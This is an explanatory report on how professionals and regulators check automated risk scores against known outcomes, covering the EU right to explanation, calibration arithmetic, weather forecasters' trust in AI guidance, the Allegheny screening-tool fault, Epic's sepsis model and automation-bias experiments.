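In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A credit score can count as such a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand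 which of her data the company used and how. It could include how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

These rights belong to the person being scored, not the professional using the score. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give organizations instructions for interpreting the output, but lawmakers have postponed most duties for such systems. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems include those for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some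 clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption encourages developers to explain their software but doesn't entitle clinicians to an explanation.

A legal right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false. In the Austrian case, the credit agency had told the customer that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit. Yet she had been turned down for a €10 contract because of the agency's assessment. A court-appointed expert proposed that the agency disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave to each factor. The expert also proposed that it disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could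 check whether the explanation was true.

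## What does comparison with known cases show?

The list of scores proposed in the Austrian case could show whether the credit agency applied one rule to everybody, but not whether people with those scores paid their bills. To find that out, someone has to compare scores with known cases, where the user already has the outcome or an agreed correct assessment.

Most professionals start with a case they remember, such as a family that scored 4 and lost a child to foster care a year later. Checking scores against an archive of past events is more systematic. Douglas County did this before launching its score by calculating scores for old reports and looking up what had happened to the children.

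A loan officer could also keep a fixed set of test cases, say 50 closed loans, and score them again whenever the developer updates the model. If one borrower's predicted risk jumps from 5% to 20%, the officer knows the change came from the model and can ask the developer to explain it.

In a silent trial, the model scores new cases but nobody acts on the scores. Duke ran one before Sepsis Watch went live. This takes longer than searching an archive, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. But the scores can't influence anyone's decisions, and the developers can't have fitted the model to those cases.

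Software can also show past cases similar to the current one and how they ended. Designers like this display because it resembles how experts reason from experience.

### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a user checks a model's yes-or-no answers in 20 old cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% limit. That is 15% after 20 cases without an error and 3% after 100.

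Probabilities are harder to check, because a single outcome rarely contradicts one. Suppose a model gives a group of families a 10% risk of removal, but their true risk is 20%. A user decides to report a problem with the model if removals reach a number that they would reach less than 5% of the time if the risk really were 10%.

| Families scored at 10% | Removals needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true risk is 10% | Chance of an alarm if the true risk is 20% |
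|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% |

With 20 families, the user will usually miss that the model understates the risk by half. The user could set the alarm to go off at four removals instead of five, but then a correct model would set it off 13% of the time.

A caseworker rarely has 100 families with the same score, but can add up the probabilities for families with different scores. If the probabilities for 50 families add up to eight, the caseworker would expect about eight of those families to have a child removed. This checks only the overall level, because scores that are too high for some families and too low for others can still give the right total.

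The calculations also assume that the cases are independent. A hundred hail forecasts for towns in one state on one afternoon may all depend on the same storm system, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts for a hundred different days.

### Weather forecasters and two new products

Weather forecasters can collect known cases quickly because they can check a hail forecast for tomorrow by the day after. A warning doesn't affect whether it hails, so forecasters can check a model's prediction whether or not they acted on it.

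For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from different offices of the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. Half had at least 16 years' experience there. Each forecaster saw one of two experimental AI products that forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Nine saw a product that estimated whether a storm would be a supercell (a rotating storm that can bring large hail and tornadoes), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. The other seven saw one that estimated the probability of hail at least an inch across.

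After a short introduction, the forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then worked through a board of six virtual sticky notes, each linked to more information about the product, and said whether each one raised their trust, lowered it or made no difference. At the end they rated the product again.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the forecasters who saw the hail product declined to give a first rating because they felt they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

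| Information on the board | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past performance | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm product) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs (hail product) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm product) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the official hail forecast (hail product) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

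The published counts for training add up to only 14. The forecaster whose trust fell wanted a larger dataset covering more years, in case the product had missed seasonal or climatic patterns. Others liked that people had labeled the storm images used for training, but one pointed out that experts disagree about how to classify storms.

Forecasters were reassured to find variables they already used among the storm product's inputs, but two were unmoved, partly because the list of inputs didn't show how sensitive the product was to each one. Forecasters disagreed most about the note on a second weather model. The developers had trained the product on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's, and two forecasters reasonably saw this as a reason for caution.

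Past performance seemed to matter a great deal to the forecasters. In a survey before the interviews, they rated 20 kinds of information about new forecasting tools. At least half called seven of these essential both for learning a tool and for using it at work. Three of the seven were about performance: how often the tool is right, how it compares with other tools, and how it fails. Most also thought it essential to see a new tool's predictions for past events while learning to use it.

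The ratings on the board are weaker evidence that forecasters weigh a product's performance record, because almost everything on the board made people trust the products more. Performance raised trust for 14 forecasters, the technique for 13, and the identity of the developers for 11. To test whether forecasters weigh the record, researchers would have to show some of them the same product with a poor record.

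Some forecasters also found the record hard to interpret. Two said they lacked the information to make sense of the statistics. Another correctly took the record to mean that the hail product did well on low-probability events, but doubted this reading because weather models usually do badly on such events.

None of this made forecasters ready to rely on the products. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience before trusting the product further. Another said that using a tool once or twice made no difference and that it had "to be multiple cases". A third described how experienced forecasters build a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does best in which weather.

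Someone who checks several models against the weather every working day can collect hundreds of known cases a year, enough to notice a fairly large error. Cains and colleagues didn't test how accurate these mental catalogs are or whether forecasters later used the products well. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) draws on 29 interviews, including these 16. It reports that some forecasters cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how well its forecasts turned out.

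### Why do child-welfare workers learn so little from outcomes?

Allegheny's call screeners seldom hear how their cases end, and by the time a two-year prediction can be checked, they have handled many other reports. The county doesn't investigate reports that are screened out, so it may never find out whether an investigation would have led to a removal.

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed hotline staff ideas for redesigning the tool. They asked six people about a confidential display of how their own past decisions had turned out. Four expected it to be at least somewhat helpful, for example in noticing their own biases. The other two were a supervisor and a screener. The supervisor said there was already too much to worry about. The screener kept a private list of cases to look up later, but said the outcomes didn't affect future decisions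 because so much else influenced those decisions. Both feared that managers would use the feedback against staff.

Another supervisor gave the example of a child who enters care because their single mother died, which nobody at the hotline could have foreseen. The supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days. That would give staff quicker and fairer feedback on their decisions, but it wouldn't test a two-year prediction. Removals within 90 days are also rarer than removals within two years, so staff would need more cases to learn anything from them.

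### A display of similar cases

Kawakami and colleagues also showed staff a sketch of a screen with the three past cases most similar to the current one and what had happened in each. The examples came from real, anonymized records. To find similar cases, the researchers converted the tool's inputs into a readable form and calculated which past cases had the closest values.

Six of the nine people asked thought such a display would be at least somewhat useful, two thought it wouldn't, and one was unsure. Supporters said it could make decisions more consistent between workers and help workers justify a recommendation. Others feared it would entrench old biases, because people might assume similar families always end up the same way. One screener doubted that the measures on the screen determined whether a child would be placed in care, and another said the display's usefulness would depend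 on how much staff knew about the earlier case.

One supervisor rejected the whole idea of comparing cases: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." This is a good objection to this display, because three cases are too few to estimate a rate. If families like this one have a 31% risk of removal, there is a 33% chance that none of the three similar families had a removal, and a screener could easily take that as a sign that the current family is safe. Taken literally, though, the objection would rule out every risk score, since all of them are based on what happened to other families.

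Another weakness of the display is that it selects similar cases using only the tool's own inputs, so adding more cases wouldn't account for a fact missing from those inputs. If the adult with a criminal record has just moved out and the inputs don't include the move, the three "similar" families may all still live with such an adult, and the screen won't show the difference.

One screener asked for a more useful display that showed the tool's scores for similar past cases next to their actual outcomes. With a hundred such cases, staff could check whether the scores are calibrated for families of this kind. Kawakami and colleagues asked only for opinions on the sketches, so their study can't show how any of these displays would affect decisions.

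### Is this case unlike the ones the model learned from?

A search for similar cases can also find hardly any. The model then had few cases like the current one to learn from, so its score deserves less trust. Kawakami and colleagues sketched a warning that showed how many past cases lay within a certain distance of the current case and listed what was unusual about the current case.

Staff preferred this warning to a curve showing the score's uncertainty because it matched their idea of what makes a score doubtful. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioral problems whose score was low because the records of services provided by another county were missing. One supervisor thought the warning was unnecessary because anyone reading the report would notice that it named no perpetrator.

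Statisticians have several measures of how unusual a case is. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe one called Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how inputs usually vary together. For two inputs, let a and b be how many standard deviations each value lies above its average, and let r be the correlation between the inputs. The squared distance is then

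(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the inputs are the number of earlier referrals and the number of years a family has been known to the agency, with a correlation of 0.8. One family is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, so its squared distance is 2.5. Another is 1.5 above average on referrals and 1.5 below on years, so its squared distance is 22.5. Neither value is unusual by itself, but it is rare for a family to have many referrals in a short time. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, only 1% of families have a squared distance above about 9.2, so a program with that cutoff would flag the second family.

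A different approach compares two models. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a test with the GRACE score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death after a heart attack. The researchers built an alternative model from the same training data and ranked patients by how much the two models disagreed. For the 1% of patients on whom the models disagreed most, GRACE's predictions were close to random guessing. For the rest, it performed about as well as in earlier studies. The researchers concluded that the training data didn't represent the high-disagreement patients well, and that doctors shouldn't use the score for them.

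A warning like that covers only a few of the cases in which a score is wrong. If a model puts too much weight on old referrals, it does so for ordinary families too, and no measure of distance will flag them. An unusual case can also have a correct score.

### Four ways known cases mislead

People remember unusual cases better than ordinary ones. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 families a 10% risk, and children are removed from 100 of them. A screener hears about half of those removals, because colleagues talk about them, but about only 5% of the other 900 families. The screener knows of 50 removals among 95 families, so the model appears to understate the risk by a factor of about five. Looking up the cases that made someone curious, as the screener with the private list did, creates the same bias. A random sample of old cases avoids it.

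Acting on a risk score can prevent people from seeing the outcome they need to check it. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who work with models in banking, online retail and other industries. Participants in three of the groups described this problem.

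Checking a model only against investigated cases can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 30% of a group of 100 families would have a child removed if the agency investigated them. Staff use what they know about the families to choose the 60 that worry them most, and investigate only those. Courts remove children from 24 of the 60, or 40%. They would have removed children from only six of the other 40 families, but nobody investigates those. Anyone who looks only at the investigated families will conclude that the model's 30% is too low, although it is right for the whole group.

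Acting on a score can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a warning leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning will look like a false alarm.

The known answers may be the professional's own earlier judgments, some of which may be wrong. Suppose a doctor has classified 100 old scans as normal or abnormal, and 80 of the classifications are correct. A perfect model would agree with the doctor on 80 scans, while a model that copied the doctor would agree on all 100 and so appear to be better. A better test would compare the model with an answer that doesn't depend on the doctor, such as the result of a later biopsy.

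Finally, the developers may have used the known cases to build the model. A program that stored every past case would get all of them right but could not predict new ones. The overlap of siblings that inflated the AUC of Allegheny's first model was a milder form of this problem. A user with an archive should therefore ask which dates the training data covered and test the model on later cases. That may rule out a profession's best-known cases, since developers are likely to have used them.

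### The Epic sepsis model

The history of one sepsis model suggests that clinicians can't judge sepsis warnings very well from experience, even though they see patients' outcomes much sooner than child-welfare workers do. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It calculated a sepsis risk for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

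In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

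Most patients with alerts turned out not to have sepsis, which a nurse could have noticed at work. The model also gave no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. This was much harder to notice, because staff treating one of these patients had no particular reason to think about the model. To count the missed cases, the researchers had to look at every patient, including those without alerts.

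Epic and Michigan reported different figures partly because they defined sepsis differently. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting what a doctor had already recognized.

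Later tests produced results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined results from 11 sites with about 923,000 patients and got an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely even among nine hospitals in one network. At the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56, hardly better than chance. At the two with the lowest rates, 4% to 5%, both AUCs were 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. So a doctor who moved between these hospitals couldn't safely assume the model would be as reliable as before.

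Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still had the first.

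The new version still needs local testing. Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

The developer also advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the share of cases caught there falls from 60% to about 42%.

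In this test, what staff did could also distort the recorded outcomes. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognized or treated didn't count against the model. An alert could also prompt the orders that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues considered this a risk, but sepsis rates stayed similar after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

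A silent trial avoids the second problem. In 2024 the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston ran the new version without showing its scores to clinical teams. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues analyzed 31,951 stays in two ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They first judged each patient by their highest score, as many studies do, and found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

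The first method makes the model look better for two reasons. For patients who developed sepsis, it ignores false alerts that came more than eight hours before onset. The other patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so most had little time to set off a false alert. The hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a nurse responding to alerts experiences.

When Wong and colleagues judged individual scores, they got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, higher than Tufts did. Their hospitals had adjusted the model to local patients and Tufts had not, and the two teams calculated AUC differently. Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could silence a later true one. Settings like this can therefore affect how reliable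 a model is in use, and a test of the model alone would miss their effect.

### What validators in banks do

In a large bank, loan officers rely on other staff or outside experts to test whether a credit model works, usually before anyone uses it. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on April 17, 2026, to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand models, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed.

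Validators first examine the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data. Sudjianto and Zhang, writing under the earlier guidance, describe checking the data for missing or impossible values and comparing the model with simpler and more complex ones. If a simple model predicts defaults equally well, the bank has little reason to use a complex one that nobody can interpret.

They then compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, including outcomes from people and periods the developers didn't use. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or the economy change. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor. Even if the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can record the scores and compare them with later defaults.

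Loan officers and other users also help check a model. The Federal Reserve notes that managers may question a model's methods when its results surprise them, and that such questions can improve the model. Validators can then check the surprising result against thousands of loans, which the person who noticed it usually can't do.

The guidance is not binding. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

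Even independent validators have no repayment record for the people a bank turned down. To get one, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject.

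## Do professionals catch wrong scores in practice?

Professionals often reach a sensible decision despite a wrong score, but there is much less evidence that they notice when a system keeps producing wrong scores. The most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a software fault gave call screeners wrong scores for about two and a half years. Screeners investigated many of the families whose scores were too low, but they didn't know about the fault. In experiments, clinicians who received deliberately wrong advice often followed it.

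### Two scores for the same family

The Allegheny tool collects its inputs from several databases when a screener runs it. Some of the queries wrongly returned zero, so the inputs could show no earlier referrals for a parent who had several. Analysts later reran the model with the correct inputs, which gave each referral both the score the screener saw and the score the screener should have seen.

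De-Arteaga and colleagues compared both scores with staff decisions on 11,802 referrals. They left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, because screeners had no decision to make on those.

A corrected score can still be a poor prediction, and some of the differences between the original and corrected scores weren't errors. If staff learned after the first run that a different person was the alleged perpetrator, the corrected score used information that the screener didn't have.

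In a 2022 reanalysis with more statistical controls, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, of 10,946 referrals after the launch, the score shown was too low for 53%, too high for 24%, and correct for 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% of scores were off by more than five points. But even a small error could matter near a removal score of 18, where the tool was supposed to flag the report as a mandatory screen-in.

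| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag due under the corrected score | 891 | 1,958 |
| No flag due | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool omitted 69% of the flags it should have shown, and it showed very few false ones. This is the pattern to expect from false zeros, because missing records usually make a family look safer than it is.

### What screeners did with the wrong scores

Screeners treated families with the same shown score differently, so they were not simply following the number on the screen. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

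The pattern was similar at the bottom of the scale. Staff investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small share of those with the lowest corrected scores. When a referral should have had a flag, staff investigated it at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The outcomes suggest that many of these investigations were justified. When staff investigated a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county later offered services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for other families in that range. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the caseworkers who offer services work for the same agency as the screeners and can see the same records. But unlike the screeners, the caseworkers had also visited the families.

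Staff were much less successful at catching scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated these families about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. In a later analysis of 14,475 referrals, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports the same imbalance after adjusting for the allegations and other facts about each case. The chance of investigation was 12 percentage points higher when a score was too low than when the same score was correct, but less than four points lower when it was too high.

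One possible reason is that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. Another is that a score that is too low is easier to notice. A screener who has read about four earlier referrals has an obvious reason to doubt a low score, but the file may contain nothing as concrete to show that a score is a little too high.

### Did they notice the errors or ignore the scores?

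These results look like good detective work, but staff who paid no attention to the scores could have produced them too.

In the invented model, two families each have an adult with a criminal record and no small child, and the screen shows a 12% risk for both. The first family has no earlier referrals, so its score is correct. The second has four, which the software has read as zero, and its score should be 31%. A screener who reads the files and never looks at a score will probably investigate families like the second more often. If all screeners worked this way, and investigated 60% of families like the second and 30% of families like the first, they would reproduce the Allegheny figures without noticing any wrong scores.

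The best evidence against this explanation is that decisions changed when the tool was launched. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores that earlier families would have received. Staff had investigated 58% of those who would have been due a flag, compared with 71% after the launch. The rise began in the month of the launch, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at around 45%. In the reanalysis, they compared 2015 with the first months of 2016, before anyone had seen a score, and found no similar change. The shift after the launch also appeared among screeners who had handled at least 500 cases in each period, so new staff can't fully explain it.

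So the tool's arrival probably affected decisions, but it is less clear that the scores on the screen did. Most families that should have received a flag did not, yet staff investigated them about as often as families that did. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this surprising. They point out that the scores shown for most of these families were still fairly high, and suggest that the launch may have made staff pay more attention to family history in the records. If that is right, the tool could have changed how screeners worked without their relying on the score for any particular family.

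Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarizes a commissioned study that found smaller differences in outcomes between White and Black children after the county introduced the tool. The evaluation attributes the change to the tool together with the policy and practice changes around it, so this later evidence doesn't settle whether professionals catch wrong scores.

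Decisions to investigate matched the displayed score more closely after the county repaired the fault in February 2019. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that, among black and white children, each extra point on the score was associated with a chance of investigation 0.6 percentage points higher before the repair and 1.9 percentage points higher afterward, taking account of other facts about the case. Staff may have relied more on the score once it made sense to them. But they may also have kept reading the files exactly as before, in which case repairing the inputs would have brought the scores closer to the files and so to their decisions. The county had also introduced a new version of the model a few months earlier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the repair.

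### Could the wrong scores still have done harm?

De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict the gap between the two scores from the facts of a case much better than chance, so the fault did not affect cases at random. This makes sense if false zeros distorted the scores most in cases with many records to lose.

The reanalysis compared families with the same corrected score. Those whose shown score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as those whose shown score was right. If staff had only recognized the errors and corrected for them, they would have treated the two groups alike. Most likely, the families whose shown score was too low were in more danger than even the corrected score suggested. Among the families investigated, those whose shown score was too low also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened.

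De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff avoided errors of omission, meaning they didn't overlook families just because the tool had failed to mark them as risky, but this seems too strong. For example, staff might have investigated 75% of the families whose records had gone missing if they had seen no score, but only 60% after seeing a falsely low one. The low score would then have led them to pass over 15 families in every 100. Yet they would still have investigated these families twice as often as others with the same shown score, and the analysis would have counted this as a success. The results rule out blind obedience to the score, but they can't rule out that wrong scores had a moderate influence on staff decisions.

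A better test would compare decisions on similar families with and without the error. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out the wrong scores it would have given families from before the launch.

### When the screen wrongly called for an investigation

False flags were harder to override than wrong scores because staff needed a supervisor's approval. In the 2020 study, staff investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those with a false flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong.

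But there were very few false flags. With the reanalysis's 41 cases, a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 66%.

The 57% could also occur if staff were deferring to the flag. Most correctly flagged families have worrying records, so staff would investigate them more often than wrongly flagged ones even if nobody suspected an error. Testing whether a false flag has any effect requires comparing wrongly flagged families with similar families who got no flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in the reanalysis and found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.5 times as high for the wrongly flagged families. Investigations of these families also led to services less often than investigations of similar families.

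This looks like automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as a slight tendency and consider the sample too small to be sure. The difference in investigations had a p-value of 0.02, which did not meet the strict 0.01 threshold they had chosen. The finding is still a reason to be careful with the more positive 2020 result, since this tendency appeared in the part of the system where the tool put the most pressure on staff.

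### Did experience help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff had coped well partly because many had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to working with the raw records. If so, staff hired after the tool was introduced should have done worse.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this with 76 screeners. Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it. Another 16 had started after the launch and handled at least 300, and the remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff who helped with the caseload.

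The senior screeners investigated more families at every score, but all three groups handled scores that were too low equally well. Among referrals without a flag, each group was about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when a score was too low than when the same score was correct.

This is evidence that screeners didn't have to be veterans to compensate for the fault. It fits the simpler explanation that anyone who read the file would see the missing history. But the newer screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and under the same supervisors, so the result doesn't show how an office would manage if nobody in it had ever worked without a score.

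When the score on a flagged referral was too high, supervisors seemed somewhat more willing to drop the investigation if a senior screener had handled the report. Senior screeners may have been better at arguing for an override, but the difference between them and other screeners was small enough to be due to chance.

### Judges with miscalculated guidelines

A study of Maryland courts comes closer to testing whether a wrong figure changes a decision. Under the state's sentencing guidelines, someone fills in a worksheet about the crime and the defendant's record to calculate a recommended sentence, and sometimes gets the calculation wrong. Judges may depart from the recommendation.

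It is usually hard to tell whether guidelines influence judges, because a judge may favor the same sentence anyway. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, got around this problem by using calculation errors on the worksheets. If judges ignore the recommendation, these errors shouldn't affect the sentence.

The mistakes affected sentences for violent crimes. Judges were more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. In a 2011 working-paper version of the study, the researchers reported errors in about 10% of recommendations. They found no sign that errors influenced sentences for property crimes, and suggested that judges had enough experience with such cases not to need the guidelines.

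Allegheny's screeners resisted scores that were too low, while Maryland's judges were more easily swayed by them. So there is no general rule that people catch underestimates and miss overestimates. Which errors they catch probably depends on which mistake they fear more and how much trouble it is to depart from the score.

### Clinicians with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can't ethically give hotline workers false scores for real children, but they can give clinicians wrong advice about past or invented patients. They then know which advice is wrong and can assign the errors to cases at random.

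Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had been trained in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors got correct advice on every case, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, even though both could also use conventional medical sources.

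Professionals sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI even after forming their own opinion. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

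Two earlier experiments had found larger effects. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without help. A reasonably good model raised it by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Explaining what the biased model had relied on didn't significantly reduce that drop, much as showing people a model's weights didn't help them catch inflated apartment prices.

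In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. Each assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
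|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, which would account for part of the drop in accuracy.

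None of these clinicians was treating a real patient, and some may have taken less care than they would at work. They may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't show them useless advice. But the researchers deliberately assigned the wrong advice, so these experiments give much clearer evidence than Allegheny that bad output can cause bad decisions.

### Why did Allegheny's screeners do better?

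The screeners had separate access to the evidence, because the fault put zeros into the model but left the original records unchanged. A screener who opened the file could still see the earlier referrals. But the clinicians also had the patients' histories or images, so access can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of evidence probably matters too. Anyone can see that a family has four earlier referrals, but deciding how suspicious a shadow on a mammogram looks takes judgment, which a suggestion can influence. Access to the records also would not have helped if they had been wrong, as Glenn Rodríguez's form was.

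The screeners also saw the evidence before the score, because they took the call and entered the details of the report before running the tool. In the mammography experiment, participants saw the suggestion from the start. Rosbach and colleagues' result suggests that working in this order doesn't protect people completely, but it does at least give them an opinion of their own to weigh against the score.

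Having more time may also have helped. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process. Radiologists usually have far less time for a mammogram. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each written case, and many still accepted wrong advice.

Staff did well with low scores and seem to have done worse with false flags, possibly because flags were harder to overrule. Under the first version of the tool, a screener who distrusted a score of 6 could recommend an investigation without special permission. Going against a flag took a supervisor's approval and, later, a written justification as well. This explanation is plausible, but 41 false flags are too few to confirm it.

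### Who found the fault?

The screeners corrected many individual cases, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* states that they were unaware of the fault. The fault lasted until February 2019, by which time the county had replaced the first version of the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the county discovered it some time after the launch, but none of the three studies of the fault explains how.

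The error would have been hard for screeners to discover. The scores shown to senior screeners averaged 13.5 when they should have averaged 14.6, but screeners never saw those averages, so they wouldn't have noticed the one-point difference. The screen also didn't display the inputs, so a screener who thought a score was too low couldn't see that the model had counted no earlier referrals. They could just as easily have concluded that the model gave referrals little weight.

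De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault. They also warn that it might have made things worse, because staff who trusted the display might have stopped opening the original files. Those files allowed staff to make good decisions despite the fault.

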